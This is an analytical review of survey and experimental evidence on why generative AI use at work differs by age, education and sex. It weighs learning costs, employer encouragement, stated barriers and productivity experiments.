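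Graduates' lead is greatest where AI is most useful, which could mean that they gain more from it, but the same pattern can also arise if using AI takes them less time. Suppose that using AI takes graduates between 0 and 100 minutes a week and other workers between 20 and 120, with people spread evenly over each range. In an occupation where AI saves 10 minutes a week, 10% of graduates and nobody else will use it. In one where it saves 50 minutes, 50% of graduates and 30% of other workers will. The gap doubles from 10 points to 20, although AI saves everyone in an occupation the same amount of time.

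The gap between men and women also grew with exposure. Men had no lead in the least exposed fifth of the workforce but were 7.5 points ahead in the most exposed fifth, even though education gave them no advantage. Almost any difference in people's willingness or ability to use the tool should produce a gap that widens with exposure, so the widening isn't a sign of skill bias in particular.

Part of the graduates' lead came from doing different work within the same group. Use rose faster with exposure among employees whose jobs involved solving problems, learning new things and doing complex tasks, and among those with more influence over decisions at work. Allowing for these and the other characteristics reduced the estimated lead of graduates by almost 30%. Henseke reports a similar result from Germany. Arntz and colleagues found that education and job complexity were the strongest individual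 predictors of AI use there, and that workplace and region mattered less than skill.

Henseke used age only as a control, so his paper can't help to choose between the explanations for the age gap.

### Why schooling mattered in Korea and Europe but not in Denmark

The three studies differ in several ways that could account for their results on education.

| Study | When | Workers | Occupational comparison | Result for education |
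|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | November 2023 to January 2024 | 11 exposed occupations in Denmark | Single occupations, such as accountants | No correlation with use for work |
| Henseke | 2024, mostly the first half | Employees in 35 countries | Broad groups, such as legal, social and cultural professionals | Graduates' lead grows by 2.7 points per standard deviation of exposure |
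| Suh and Oh | May and June 2025 | All occupations in Korea | Sample drawn from 53 groups | Four-year graduates 12.8 points ahead of high school |

The surveys' dates are a poor explanation for their different results. Most of the European interviews were within months of the Danish survey, yet they showed a difference between graduates and others. If graduates learn new tools faster, their lead should also have been largest at the beginning, when the Danish survey took place. The date could help explain the Korean result if better models had made AI more useful for graduates' work by 2025, but not the European result.

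The range of occupations is a better explanation, though probably not because education stops mattering once everyone has a job in which ChatGPT is useful. Henseke found that a degree made more difference in exposed occupations. If the same were true in Denmark, choosing 11 exposed occupations should have made an education gap easier to find.

The Danish selection does limit the variety of schooling. Most people within an occupation such as teaching or law have similar qualifications, so comparing colleagues leaves few differences to study. The estimates for schooling and grades also leave out anyone without a high school diploma on record and nearly everyone over 38. They can show whether a master's degree makes a difference among young professionals, but not whether graduates differ from people who left school at 16.

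People who reach a professional job without the usual degree are also unlike most people without one. A software developer who never went to university probably got the job by being good with computers, which also makes early use of ChatGPT more likely. Comparing such developers with graduate colleagues therefore understates how much education matters between two people chosen at random. The Korean and European comparisons also have this problem, but it is likely to be worse in a sample made up largely of professional occupations.

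Broad occupational groups cause the opposite error. Suppose that 60% of analysts and 20% of receptionists use AI, whatever their education, and that a survey puts both in one group of office workers. If three-quarters of the graduates in the group are analysts and three-quarters of the other workers are receptionists, 50% of the graduates and 30% of the others will use AI. The regression will show a 20-point education gap within the group, even though there is no gap among analysts or among receptionists.

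This can happen in the European survey because its occupational groups are broad. One group, legal, social and cultural professionals, includes lawyers, journalists and musicians. Henseke partly corrected for the problem by using questions about tasks, and his estimate fell when he did, which suggests that the problem was real. Suh and Oh also controlled for physical work and for the share of time people spent on their main tasks, but these are rough measures of what someone does all day. The 12.8-point lead of Korean graduates is therefore probably larger than the difference between a graduate and a high school leaver who do the same work.

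The age gap is less open to this objection. In Denmark it persisted among people who had the same narrowly defined occupation, the same workplace and similar tasks, at 4.8 percentage points for every ten-year difference in age. No study here finds an education gap in an equally close comparison.

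## Tests of whether learning costs limit use

None of the comparisons so far measured how hard people found it to learn generative AI. This is difficult to ask about, because someone who has never used a chatbot can only guess how long it would take to learn. Bick and colleagues instead looked for a pattern that learning costs would produce. If getting started is the hard part, people who have learned to use AI for one purpose should find it easier to use for others.

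Their data come from four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers typed in their occupation, saw a list of its ten most important tasks, and picked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used AI for their job then said which of these tasks they regularly used it for.

### Differences between people who do the same task

People who do the same task differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it. Of all the detailed tasks, reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate of AI use, at 61%, so almost four in ten workers who did it didn't use AI. Bick and colleagues measured what share of this variation different facts about the task and the worker could explain. A share of 100% would mean that these facts predicted every answer correctly, and 0% would mean that they predicted no better than the overall rate.

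| Facts used to predict whether a worker uses AI for a task | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| The task | 11.2% |
| The task, plus age, education, sex and race | 12.7% |
| The task, plus a separate term for each person | 44.0% |

The separate term, which gives each worker their own baseline rate of use, adds almost 33 percentage points. Age, education, sex and race together account for only 1.5 of those points. Most of the difference between people is therefore within demographic groups, such as between two 30-year-old graduates who do the same task, one with AI and one without.

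Even when the age and education gaps are large, it can be hard to predict whether any one person uses AI. Suppose that 20% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size use it. If we guess 30% for everybody, our average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If we know which group each person belongs to, the error is 0.16 in one group and 0.24 in the other, or 0.20 on average. Knowing the group removes less than 5% of the error, although people in one group are twice as likely to use AI.

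The same arithmetic helps to interpret the 1.5 points. The rates for individual tasks imply that workers used AI for about 20% of the tasks they did. If two groups of equal size did the same tasks, and one used AI for 15% of them and the other for 25%, group membership would explain about 1.6% of the variation in use. So the result is compatible with a ten-point gap between people doing the same task. But it covers four characteristics at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap is associated with age and how much with education.

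The personal term is also hard to interpret because it captures anything that is the same across all of a person's tasks, including how easily they learn, how much they gain from AI, whether their employer allows it, and whether they tend to tick every box in a survey. The survey's format also makes the term larger, because only people who said they used AI for their job saw the question about tasks, and everyone else counts as not using it for any. If 45% of workers use AI and do so for 45% of their tasks, that yes-or-no answer accounts for about 30% of the variation. Someone who misunderstood the yes-or-no question would be wrong on every task.

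### Adding experience to the adoption rule

Bick and colleagues let *p*, the personal part of the cost in their adoption rule, fall with experience:

p(i) = p₀(i) − θE(i)

Here *p₀* is the personal cost a worker starts with, *E* is their experience with generative AI, and *θ* is how much each unit of experience reduces that cost.

Learning of this kind can lead workers with different jobs to differ in their use of AI even on tasks they share. Suppose two workers both start with a personal cost of 40 minutes a week, and that using AI for any task reduces it to 25. One has three tasks, for which AI would save 50, 30 and 10 minutes. She starts with the 50-minute task, and once her cost has fallen, the 30-minute task becomes worthwhile too. Her colleague has only the tasks that save 30 and 10 minutes, so he never starts. A survey would find that she uses AI for the 30-minute task and he doesn't,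 though they were equally good at learning and would save the same time on it.

People with a low *p₀* start sooner and so gain more experience, but they would use AI widely even if *θ* were zero. This makes learning hard to tell apart from enthusiasm. Bick and colleagues tried three ways to separate them.

### Time since starting

Among 6,565 workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, or about 9% of the 4.7 tasks that the average worker does. The comparison controls for age, sex, occupation and number of tasks, but not education, so part of the difference may come from graduates having started earlier.

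Enthusiasm could explain the rest, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge. It could also be that people who find few uses for AI are more likely to quit. For example, if half of new users find one use and half find three, they average two. If half of those with one use quit within six months, the average among the remaining users rises to 2.3, even though nobody has learned anything.

Usage records for Claude have the same weakness. Anthropic (2026) used a February 2026 sample to compare conversations from people who had signed up at least six months earlier with those from newer users. The earlier group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 points after further controls, including country and the version of Claude. It may reflect improvement with practice, or the fact that people who found Claude disappointing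 had mostly left by then. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and sign-up date is a rough measure of experience, since a new customer may have used ChatGPT for years.

### From one task to another

Evidence that using AI for some tasks makes people use it for others would be a more direct sign of learning. People who use AI for a share of their other tasks that is ten percentage points higher are about six percentage points more likely to use it for a given task. Enthusiasm for AI would also produce this link, so Bick and colleagues needed an instrument, which here means something that affects a person's use of AI on other tasks but is unrelated to their enthusiasm.

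The instrument is how often other people use AI for the same tasks. For example, two office managers might both schedule meetings, but one also prepares research reports, for which 61% of workers use AI, while the other arranges deliveries, for which nobody in the survey does. These rates come from other workers' answers, so the managers' own enthusiasm doesn't affect them. If managers who write reports also use AI more for scheduling, they may well have learned to use it while working on the reports.

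This reasoning assumes that keen people don't end up with AI-friendly tasks. It would fail if the first manager took on the reports because she likes working with computers. It would also fail if scheduling meant something different in the two jobs, such as writing emails in one and making phone calls in the other. An employer might also buy a ChatGPT subscription for staff who write reports, who could then use it for scheduling too. AI use really would then spread between tasks, but because of access rather than learning.

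The assumption is more believable when the comparison is between people in similar occupations. The table shows what happens as the comparison gets closer.

| Comparison | Effect of a ten-point rise in AI use on other tasks (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 7.0 | 6.3 to 7.8 |
| Workers in the same broad occupational group | 5.5 | 4.1 to 6.8 |
| Workers in the same detailed occupation | 1.3 | −5.4 to 8.0 |

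Bick and colleagues base their conclusion on the estimates of 7.0 and 5.5, and put the last one in an appendix because it is unreliable. It compares people in the same detailed occupation, who do nearly the same tasks, so the instrument hardly varies among them. The last estimate is compatible both with no learning and with as much learning as the others imply.

The evidence is therefore weakest where the assumption is safest. The broad occupational groups combine jobs with very different AI use. Office and administrative support, for example, includes receptionists, who rarely use AI for their job, and insurance claims clerks, 34% of whom do. If receptionists avoid AI for reasons such as dealing with visitors all day or having little say over their software, the comparison will wrongly attribute some of that to a lack of learning. The estimates also get smaller with each closer comparison,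 which would happen if keen workers were concentrated in certain occupations, but the last estimate is too imprecise to confirm this.

### From work to home

Bick and colleagues used the same instrument to test whether using AI at work leads people to use it outside work. Among 11,609 workers, those whose tasks led them to use AI at work were about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home, with a margin of error from 25 to 76 points. Employers' rules or subscriptions are less likely to explain this result, because people can use a free chatbot at home whatever their employer decides.

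The instrument could still fail here because someone whose job involves analyzing data may also keep detailed household accounts, and so have more use for AI at home regardless of what they learned at work. This estimate again compares people within broad occupational groups.

If using AI at work leads people to use it at home, differences in jobs can produce sizable gaps in home use. Suppose graduates are 20 percentage points ahead in use at work only because of the jobs they hold. If half of that lead carries over, they will be about 10 points ahead at home.

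### Learning costs and the gaps between groups

Together, the three results make it likely that starting to use AI takes real effort and that experience reduces this effort. Each result has a plausible alternative explanation, but the alternatives differ. For example, if people who find few uses for AI give up on it, that could explain why longer-standing users have more uses for it, but not why people whose work tasks suit AI use it more at home.

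These tests don't show that learning costs more for older or less educated people. Every estimate is an average for the whole workforce. The regressions include age, and sometimes education, only as controls, so the results would look the same if everyone found AI equally hard to learn. To test the digital-native account, researchers would need to estimate *p₀* or *θ* separately for younger and older workers. Evidence that older workers need more experience before they extend AI to a new task would support the account.

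Learning can also widen a gap between groups even when both need the same effort to learn. Graduates are more likely to have at least one task for which AI is obviously useful, like the worker with the 50-minute task. They learn to use AI on that task and then try it on others. The education gap would then partly reflect experience that graduates gained because of their jobs, not because of a greater ability to learn.

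Direct evidence on schooling is limited. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45, in which more educated participants used an AI assistant somewhat more effectively. That fits the idea that schooling helps people work with AI, but using a tool better doesn't necessarily mean finding it easier to start.

### Experience with earlier language tools

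Another test is whether people's earlier experience with technology accounts for the gaps. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, did this with 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. They asked which of five older kinds of software each person had used: machine translation, voice assistants, writing assistants such as Grammarly, speech transcription, and programs that read text aloud. The number used was the person's experience score.

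The number of tools a person had used was the strongest positive predictor of having used a chatbot in the past year. Each additional tool was associated with 1.86 times the odds of using one (the number of users per non-user). A person who had used three more tools than someone of the same age, sex, education and income would have more than six times the odds.

The age gap was only slightly smaller among people with equal experience, which suggests that familiarity with technology explains little of it.

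| Group | Had used a chatbot | Odds, before adding experience | Odds, after adding experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 92% | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 35–54 | 85% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Aged 55–64 | 77% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Aged 65 and over | 61% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Non-graduates | 71% | 1 | 1 |
| Graduates | 85% | 1.72 | 1.63 |

The odds compare older age groups with the youngest group, and graduates with non-graduates. On the regression's logarithmic scale, adding experience reduced the age differences by 9 to 15% and the education difference by about 10%.

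Experience can be a strong predictor and still explain little of the age gap if young and old people have similar amounts of it. The change in the odds implies, roughly, that respondents aged 55 to 64 had used only about a third of a tool fewer than comparable people under 35. This small difference may reflect who answered the survey more than it reflects Italians in general. Savoldi and colleagues recruited through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, and people chose whether to take part. Graduates made up 69% of the sample, compared with about 15% of the population. Older people who answer an online survey about language technology have probably used more of it than most people their age.

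The score is also a crude measure of what the digital-native account describes. It counts whether people had ever used a tool, so a daily user of voice assistants scores the same as someone who tried one once. Adults can take up all five tools, and the score includes no information about childhood. An older person might have used translation software many times and still be slower with a new interface. The result counts against the idea that familiarity with similar software explains most of the age gap, but younger and older people may still differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

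It also doesn't show that experience with the older tools made chatbots easier to learn. People who enjoy new technology try all of it, and someone who writes in two languages for a living has a use for both translation software and ChatGPT. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) also finds more use of generative AI among both men and women with higher digital literacy, but the same objection applies to that finding.

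Savoldi and colleagues also asked chatbot users to rate their own skills with language technology, including whether they felt prepared to use it and could recognize its errors. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 0.36 for those aged 18 to 34, 0.31 for those aged 35 to 54, and 0.21 for those aged 55 to 64. Only users aged 65 and over, most of them past working age, rated themselves much lower, at −0.22. So even if AI is harder for older people of working age, those who use it seem to feel almost as capable as younger users. But those who struggled most may never have become users, and people can misjudge their own skill.

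Of the 373 non-users in the survey, 40% didn't know that chatbots existed or didn't know how to use them. The rest preferred not to use one or saw no need. The 40% figure overstates how much the difficulty of learning limits use, because it includes people who had never heard of chatbots.

### Students as early users

The age gap among young Danish workers may have arisen partly because the youngest had recently been students. If experience with generative AI carries over from study to work, as it seems to from work to home, people who were students after November 2022 would already have learned to use it when they started their first jobs.

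Students use generative AI a great deal. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the 634 students surveyed, 83% used generative AI during the semester, including only 9% who had started using it for academic work before spring 2023. At about the same time, 45% of American adults under 65 used it at all. Only about a quarter of the invited students responded, but a separate survey by the student newspaper found a similar rate of use, 85%.

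Surveys beyond Middlebury also found high rates of generative AI use. Contractor and Reyes cite rates of 87.5% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 85% among American college students in 2025. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by HEPI, a higher education think tank, in which 94% of students in Britain used generative AI for assessed work.

Students' coursework, as well as their generation, seems to affect whether they use AI. At Middlebury, 87% of natural science majors used it, compared with 54% of literature majors. Both groups grew up with much the same technology, so upbringing is a poor explanation for the 33-point gap. Some of the gap may exist because keener users choose science or because literature students object to AI on principle. Among users, the most common purposes were explaining concepts (85%) and summarizing texts (79%). New employees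 could use these skills as soon as they started an office job.

European figures also point to study, though less clearly. In 2025, 39% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI for formal education, compared with 9% of everyone aged 16 to 74, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026). The shares using it for work were almost the same, at 15.8% and 15.1%, which Business Forum's *Eurostat* (2026) attributes mainly to the many young people who don't yet have a job. But slightly more of the young, 44%, used it for private purposes than for education. Some may have first tried chatbots through friends or out of curiosity, and only later used them for coursework.

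A head start from using ChatGPT as a student can explain only part of the age gap. Someone who graduated at 22 in the summer of 2023, after a few months with ChatGPT, turned 25 in 2026. Apart from people who studied later in life, workers who used it as students are therefore almost all in their early or mid-20s. Their head start could help to explain the lead of Korean workers in their 20s, but not the gap between Korean workers in their 40s and those in their 50s, or the drop in use after 50 in the United States. It also explains little of the education gap, because most graduates in the workforce finished their degrees before ChatGPT existed.

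The head start may also fade without practice. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment at Middlebury in which researchers allowed randomly chosen students to use AI for a learning task. Frequent use of AI for academic work was the best predictor of which of these students chose to use it, and early adoption was not a predictor. A graduate who used ChatGPT every week at college but has no use for it in her first job might soon be no more likely to use it than her older colleagues.

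Comparing people who graduated shortly before and shortly after ChatGPT appeared would help separate the effect of recent study from that of upbringing. Graduates of 2022 and 2024 were born about two years apart and grew up with nearly the same devices, but only the later group could use ChatGPT for most of their final two years. The 2024 graduates should use AI noticeably more than 2022 graduates in the same occupation if recent study matters, but the two groups should differ very little if upbringing is the cause.

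## Stated barriers and the role of employers

Surveys can also ask people why they don't use generative AI. Of the usual answers, only "I don't know how" is evidence that learning to use it is a barrier. "It's no use in my job" means the worker expects little gain. "I'm not allowed to" means the employer restricts use, which can stop even a worker who would learn quickly. "I don't want to" expresses a preference or a belief. Bick and colleagues' adoption rule includes both preferences and skills in the personal cost *p*, so someone with a high *p* may be able to learn the tool easily but dislike it.

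### Reasons people give

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, in which 51% said they never used chatbots. Pew asked these non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Eurostat reports each non-user's main reason, while Spain's statistics office, INE, let people give several. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

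| Reason for not using generative AI | US, major reason | US, major or minor reason | EU, main reason | Spain, any reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% | – | – |
| No need | – | – | 64% | 67% |
| Don't know how | 29% | 55% | 14% | 43% |
| Didn't know the tools existed | – | – | 9% | 25% |
| Privacy or security | 54% | 79% | 7% | 44% |
| Don't trust the answers | 45% | 76% | – | – |

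The share who don't know how to use the tools ranges from 14% to 55%, largely because the surveys asked differently. Respondents in Spain can say both that they see no need for a chatbot and that they don't know how to use one, while Eurostat's figures count only their main reason. Spain also had the euro area's highest shares of people who were unaware of the tools or didn't know how to use them, according to ING's *AI monthly*.

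Neither the American nor the Spanish list of barriers includes employers' rules, and all three surveys also cover people without jobs. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether workers are allowed to use AI.

"No need" is also hard to interpret. Suppose that each week AI would save a worker 20 minutes but take 30 minutes of effort. The worker could truthfully say either that it isn't useful enough or that it's too much trouble. A small improvement in usefulness or ease would be enough for the worker to start using it. People who have never tried a chatbot may also not know what it could do. The answer is evidence against the idea that most non-users want to use AI and can't work out how, but it doesn't show that learning costs are low.

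### Reasons by education and age

INE's figures show how the reasons vary with education.

| Highest education of Spanish non-users | Didn't know how | Didn't know the tools existed | No need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 55.6% | 35.3% | 62.2% |
| Lower secondary | 49.2% | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Upper secondary | 40.9% | 23.3% | 68.0% |
| First university degree | 40.5% | 18.6% | 71.6% |
| Master's degree | 35.6% | 16.3% | 70.0% |

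Non-users with more schooling were less likely to say they didn't know how to use generative AI, as the learning account predicts. But most of the decline comes before the end of secondary school. Non-users with a first degree were as likely to give this answer as those who had finished upper secondary school, so it does little to explain why graduates are more likely than that group to use generative AI. Age may account for some of the pattern, because older Spaniards tend to have less schooling. Among non-users, 53% of pensioners said they didn't know how, compared with 40% of people with jobs and 23% of students.

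Graduates were the most likely to say they had no need for AI, even though they hold more of the jobs where it is useful. This is probably because INE asked only non-users, and most graduates with an obvious use for AI had already started using it. The same selection could explain why non-users in manual jobs were no more likely to say they had no need (67%) than those in other jobs (69%).

A reason can also be equally common among non-users in two groups but hold back different shares of the groups as a whole. In the American survey, 34% of adults under 30 and 77% of those aged 65 and over never used chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues don't report reasons by age, but if not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason for 29% of non-users in both groups, it would hold back 10% of all the younger adults and 22% of all the older ones.

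The full report on the survey, *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), shows that few people of working age are non-users because they have never heard of chatbots. Among people aged 50 to 64, 42% used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, a gap of 19 points. But 11% of the older group and 7% of the younger group had heard nothing about chatbots, a difference of only 4 points. Even if all those who had heard nothing would have become users once they knew, awareness would explain about a fifth of the gap in use.

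Older people are also less confident with chatbots. About three in ten adults under 30 were extremely or very confident using them, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. These are shares of all adults, and far fewer of the older group use chatbots at all. Among users alone, the figures work out at roughly 45% and 26%, which is still a clear difference but a much smaller one in relative terms. Most people over 65 have also retired, so the comparison is a limited guide to differences among workers.

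### Training and restrictions in Denmark

In their first Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard focused on tasks for which workers themselves thought ChatGPT could halve the time. They then asked the workers who didn't intend to use it in the next two weeks why not. This largely rules out the explanation that ChatGPT is no use in their jobs.

Among these workers, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Restrictions were more common in occupations that handle sensitive information, such as financial advice and law, while teachers were more likely to say they needed training. Among workers who saw large time savings, 82% of financial advisers reported some obstacle, compared with 35% of software developers.

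Workers who said they needed training may have been held back partly by reluctance or uncertainty about what was allowed, as well as by the effort of learning to use the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard found this answer surprising because ChatGPT requires no special technical training, and they suggest that some people were reluctant to try it. The answer was 28% less common among workers who had tried ChatGPT. Even so, 13% of those who had used it and thought it could halve their time said they needed training before using it on the job. Some of them may have wanted to learn what they could safely paste into a chatbot, which is more a question of permission than of skill.

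The paper compares these reasons by occupation and sex, but not by age or schooling, so it can't show whether either obstacle contributes to the gaps.

### Encouragement in the United States and Europe

Employers may matter as much as workers do, judging by the 36% who mentioned restrictions. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Gap* with online surveys of workers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. In the 2026 round, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% in the six European countries.

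Bick and colleagues used a decomposition to explain the difference. This method estimates how much of a gap would remain if the countries had the same mix of workers and employers. Among employees, the average gap was 10.9 points, and differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 of those points. When they added whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, the model accounted for nearly the whole gap in every country except the United Kingdom. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap.

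Employer encouragement was the best predictor of which workers used AI within each country. Age, education and sex explained 9% to 14% of the variation in use. Adding occupation, industry and firm size raised this to 16% to 19%, and adding encouragement raised it to 42% to 47%. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not. Among those given tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI.

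Among workers with the same encouragement and tools, training made no difference to adoption. If difficulty in learning were the main obstacle, a course should help more than a manager's encouragement. But employers may send workers on courses because those workers are struggling, which would hide the benefit of training, and a short course may teach very little.

These comparisons don't show that encouragement causes use. Employers may encourage AI where it is most useful, or after they notice that their staff already use it. Workers who use AI may also be more likely to notice encouragement. To check for this last problem, Humlum and Vestergaard used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own in their second Danish survey, in late 2024, and found similar results. They also found that observable characteristics of firms explained only 1.3% of the variation in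 encouragement within occupations. Similar firms had often chosen different policies, so differences in size or productivity are unlikely to explain why encouraged workers use AI more, but it may still be that managers who like AI hire people who like it.

Encouragement may work partly by changing the reasons people give for not using AI. Bick and colleagues found that American workers were less likely than Europeans to say they hadn't heard of AI or that it wasn't useful for their job. Encouragement could draw workers' attention to uses they had missed, or give them time to experiment. Some who say AI isn't useful for their job may change their minds after a colleague shows them an example.

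### Adoption led by workers

Arntz and colleagues attribute a smaller role to employers, because workers' skills predicted AI use better than their workplaces did. They surveyed German employees between July and December 2024 and linked the responses to administrative records. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Workers with employer-provided tools used AI more often, received more training and reported larger productivity gains, but Arntz and colleagues conclude that formally introducing the tools didn't increase the number of users.

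The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an employer can encourage AI use without introducing a tool. If a manager tells staff to try the free version of ChatGPT, those staff count as encouraged in Bick and colleagues' survey but as informal users in the German one. Workplace characteristics are also a poor substitute for asking about encouragement. If similar German firms differ in their policies as much as similar Danish firms do, a survey could find that workplace type hardly matters even though the employer's attitude matters a great deal.

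The German survey is also less suited to measuring how many people start using AI because of their employer. Respondents reported whether their employer had introduced the main tool they used, so the survey can't show how many workers ignored a tool their employer offered. It also counted many kinds of AI, including image analysis and robots that work alongside people. This helps explain why its rate of use, 64%, was much higher than the rates Bick and colleagues found for generative AI in Europe, which ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

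Henseke agrees with Arntz and colleagues, because in his European data a degree, complex tasks and a say in workplace decisions all strengthened the link between exposure and use, while workplace size did not. But having a say in decisions is only partly a personal quality. Employees who can decide how to do their work don't have to wait for permission to try a chatbot, so the finding about workplace decisions fits an explanation based on access as well as one based on skill. Access could help explain the education gap if graduates have more say at work. It is less likely to explain the age gap, since older employees are often more senior and should have more freedom to experiment.

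Henseke also found that exposure led to more use in countries where more workers receive training. He measured workplace training in general rather than courses on AI, so this doesn't contradict Bick and colleagues' result. Workers in countries with regular training may be better at taking up new tools, as the learning account suggests. Those countries may also have better-managed firms that encourage AI, and a comparison of 35 countries can't easily separate the two explanations.

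### Employers and the age gap

The second Danish survey covered 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations as the first. According to the workers, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it and 6% prohibited it. The table gives the estimated rates of use for typical workers under different policies.

| Employer's policy | Had used a chatbot for work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
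| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% | – |
| Training only | 69% | – |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

The Danish figures support both sides of the German argument. Many workers started without any help, but use was far higher where employers were active. Training was also associated with higher use, unlike in Bick and colleagues' survey. One possible reason is that the Danish figures count anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work, and a course may get people to try one without making them lasting users.

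Encouragement could contribute to the age gap if older workers have employers who encourage AI less, or if the same policy affects older and younger workers differently. In the first Danish survey, the age gap was about 30% smaller between coworkers with similar tasks. Coworkers in the same occupation usually have the same rules, so differences between employers can explain at most about 30% of the gap, and some of that 30% comes from differences in tasks.

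The same policy may still matter more to older workers. If nobody at work has mentioned ChatGPT, a 28-year-old may assume it's fine to use, while a 58-year-old may wait to be told. Encouragement would then narrow the age gap. In the second Danish survey, the gap was about 40% smaller where employers encouraged use.

The age gap should narrow somewhat whenever use gets close to 100%. Suppose that 50% of younger workers and 32% of older workers use chatbots without encouragement, an average of 41%. If encouragement leads 60% of the non-users in each group to start, use rises to 80% and 73%, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 7, or by 60%. The actual reduction was smaller, which suggests that encouragement persuaded a slightly smaller share of older non-users than of younger ones. Something other than a lack of permission probably keeps some older workers from using chatbots.

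If the 40% difference is entirely due to encouragement, the overall age gap would shrink by a little over a quarter if all employers in these occupations encouraged chatbots, rather than the current 43%. That is a sizable effect for a policy that costs little, but most of the gap would remain. The effect also can't be attributed to permission alone, since 39% of the employers that encouraged chatbots also provided training.

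### Employers and the education gap

The Danish surveys are less helpful on education because schooling made little or no difference to AI use within the 11 occupations, so employer encouragement had hardly any gap to narrow. Across all occupations in the seven countries Bick and colleagues studied, university graduates were on average 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI.

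Employers' contribution to that gap depends on how much more often they encourage graduates than other workers. If encouragement raises use by 37 points, from 10% to 47%, and employers encourage 50% of graduates but 30% of other workers, encouragement would account for about 7 of the 25 points. It would account for all 25 only if the share of workers encouraged were 68 points higher among graduates, which is implausible. The 37-point effect is probably also too high, since workers keen on AI may choose employers that encourage it.

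Outright bans could explain even less. Suppose employers banned chatbots for 10% of workers without degrees and for no graduates, and that 41% of the affected workers would otherwise have used one. The bans would then add only about 4 percentage points to the education gap. Bans were also rare in Denmark by late 2024, at least in these occupations.

In the 2024 American survey, younger and more educated people were also more likely to use generative AI outside work, though the gaps were smaller than at work. Nobody needs an employer's permission to use a chatbot at home, so this is another reason to doubt that employers cause most of either gap.

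Access and permission could plausibly account for around a quarter of each gap. The estimate for age has some direct support from data on Danish workers in exposed occupations. The estimate for education depends on an assumed difference in encouragement, and it overlaps with the effect of jobs. In the second Danish survey, occupation explained 10.6% of the variation in encouragement, far more than firm characteristics did. If employers mainly encourage AI use in the office jobs that graduates tend to hold, encouragement is part of the effect of those jobs rather than a separate cause.

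## Experiments on who gains from AI and what makes people use it

If graduates use AI more because they gain more from it, they should still gain more when an experimenter gives everyone the same tool for the same task. Such experiments avoid the selection problem in surveys of users. They also remove much of the difficulty of starting, since participants receive an account, instructions and a reason to try the tool. The results therefore provide evidence about *g* in the adoption rule, but little evidence about *c*.

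### Larger gains for weaker workers in early experiments

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave two writing tasks to 444 professionals with college degrees, including managers, marketers and grant writers. Between the tasks, the researchers told a randomly chosen half to sign up for ChatGPT and showed them how to use it, and told the rest to sign up for an unrelated text editor. On the second task, the ChatGPT group took an average of 17 minutes, compared with 27 for the others. Graders who didn't know which group a text came from scored the ChatGPT group's texts 0.45 standard deviations higher. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), the published version covers 453 people and has similar results, with ChatGPT reducing time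 by 40% and raising quality by 18%.

People who did badly on the first task gained the most in quality. Two people whose first grades were a point apart ended up about half a point apart on the second task without ChatGPT, and a quarter of a point apart with it. But people saved about the same amount of time whatever their first grade. Weak writers who care about quality therefore have more reason to use ChatGPT than strong ones, while people who just want to finish sooner have about the same reason at any skill level.

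Quality probably became more equal because many people handed in what ChatGPT wrote. In the ChatGPT group, 68% said they had submitted its first answer without editing it, and the group's grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. Submitting unedited answers is harder when the work requires knowledge that ChatGPT lacks. Two weeks after the experiment, most participants who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said this was because it lacked such knowledge. Noy also said in MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that the time savings may be smaller in real work because people have to check facts and write prompts.

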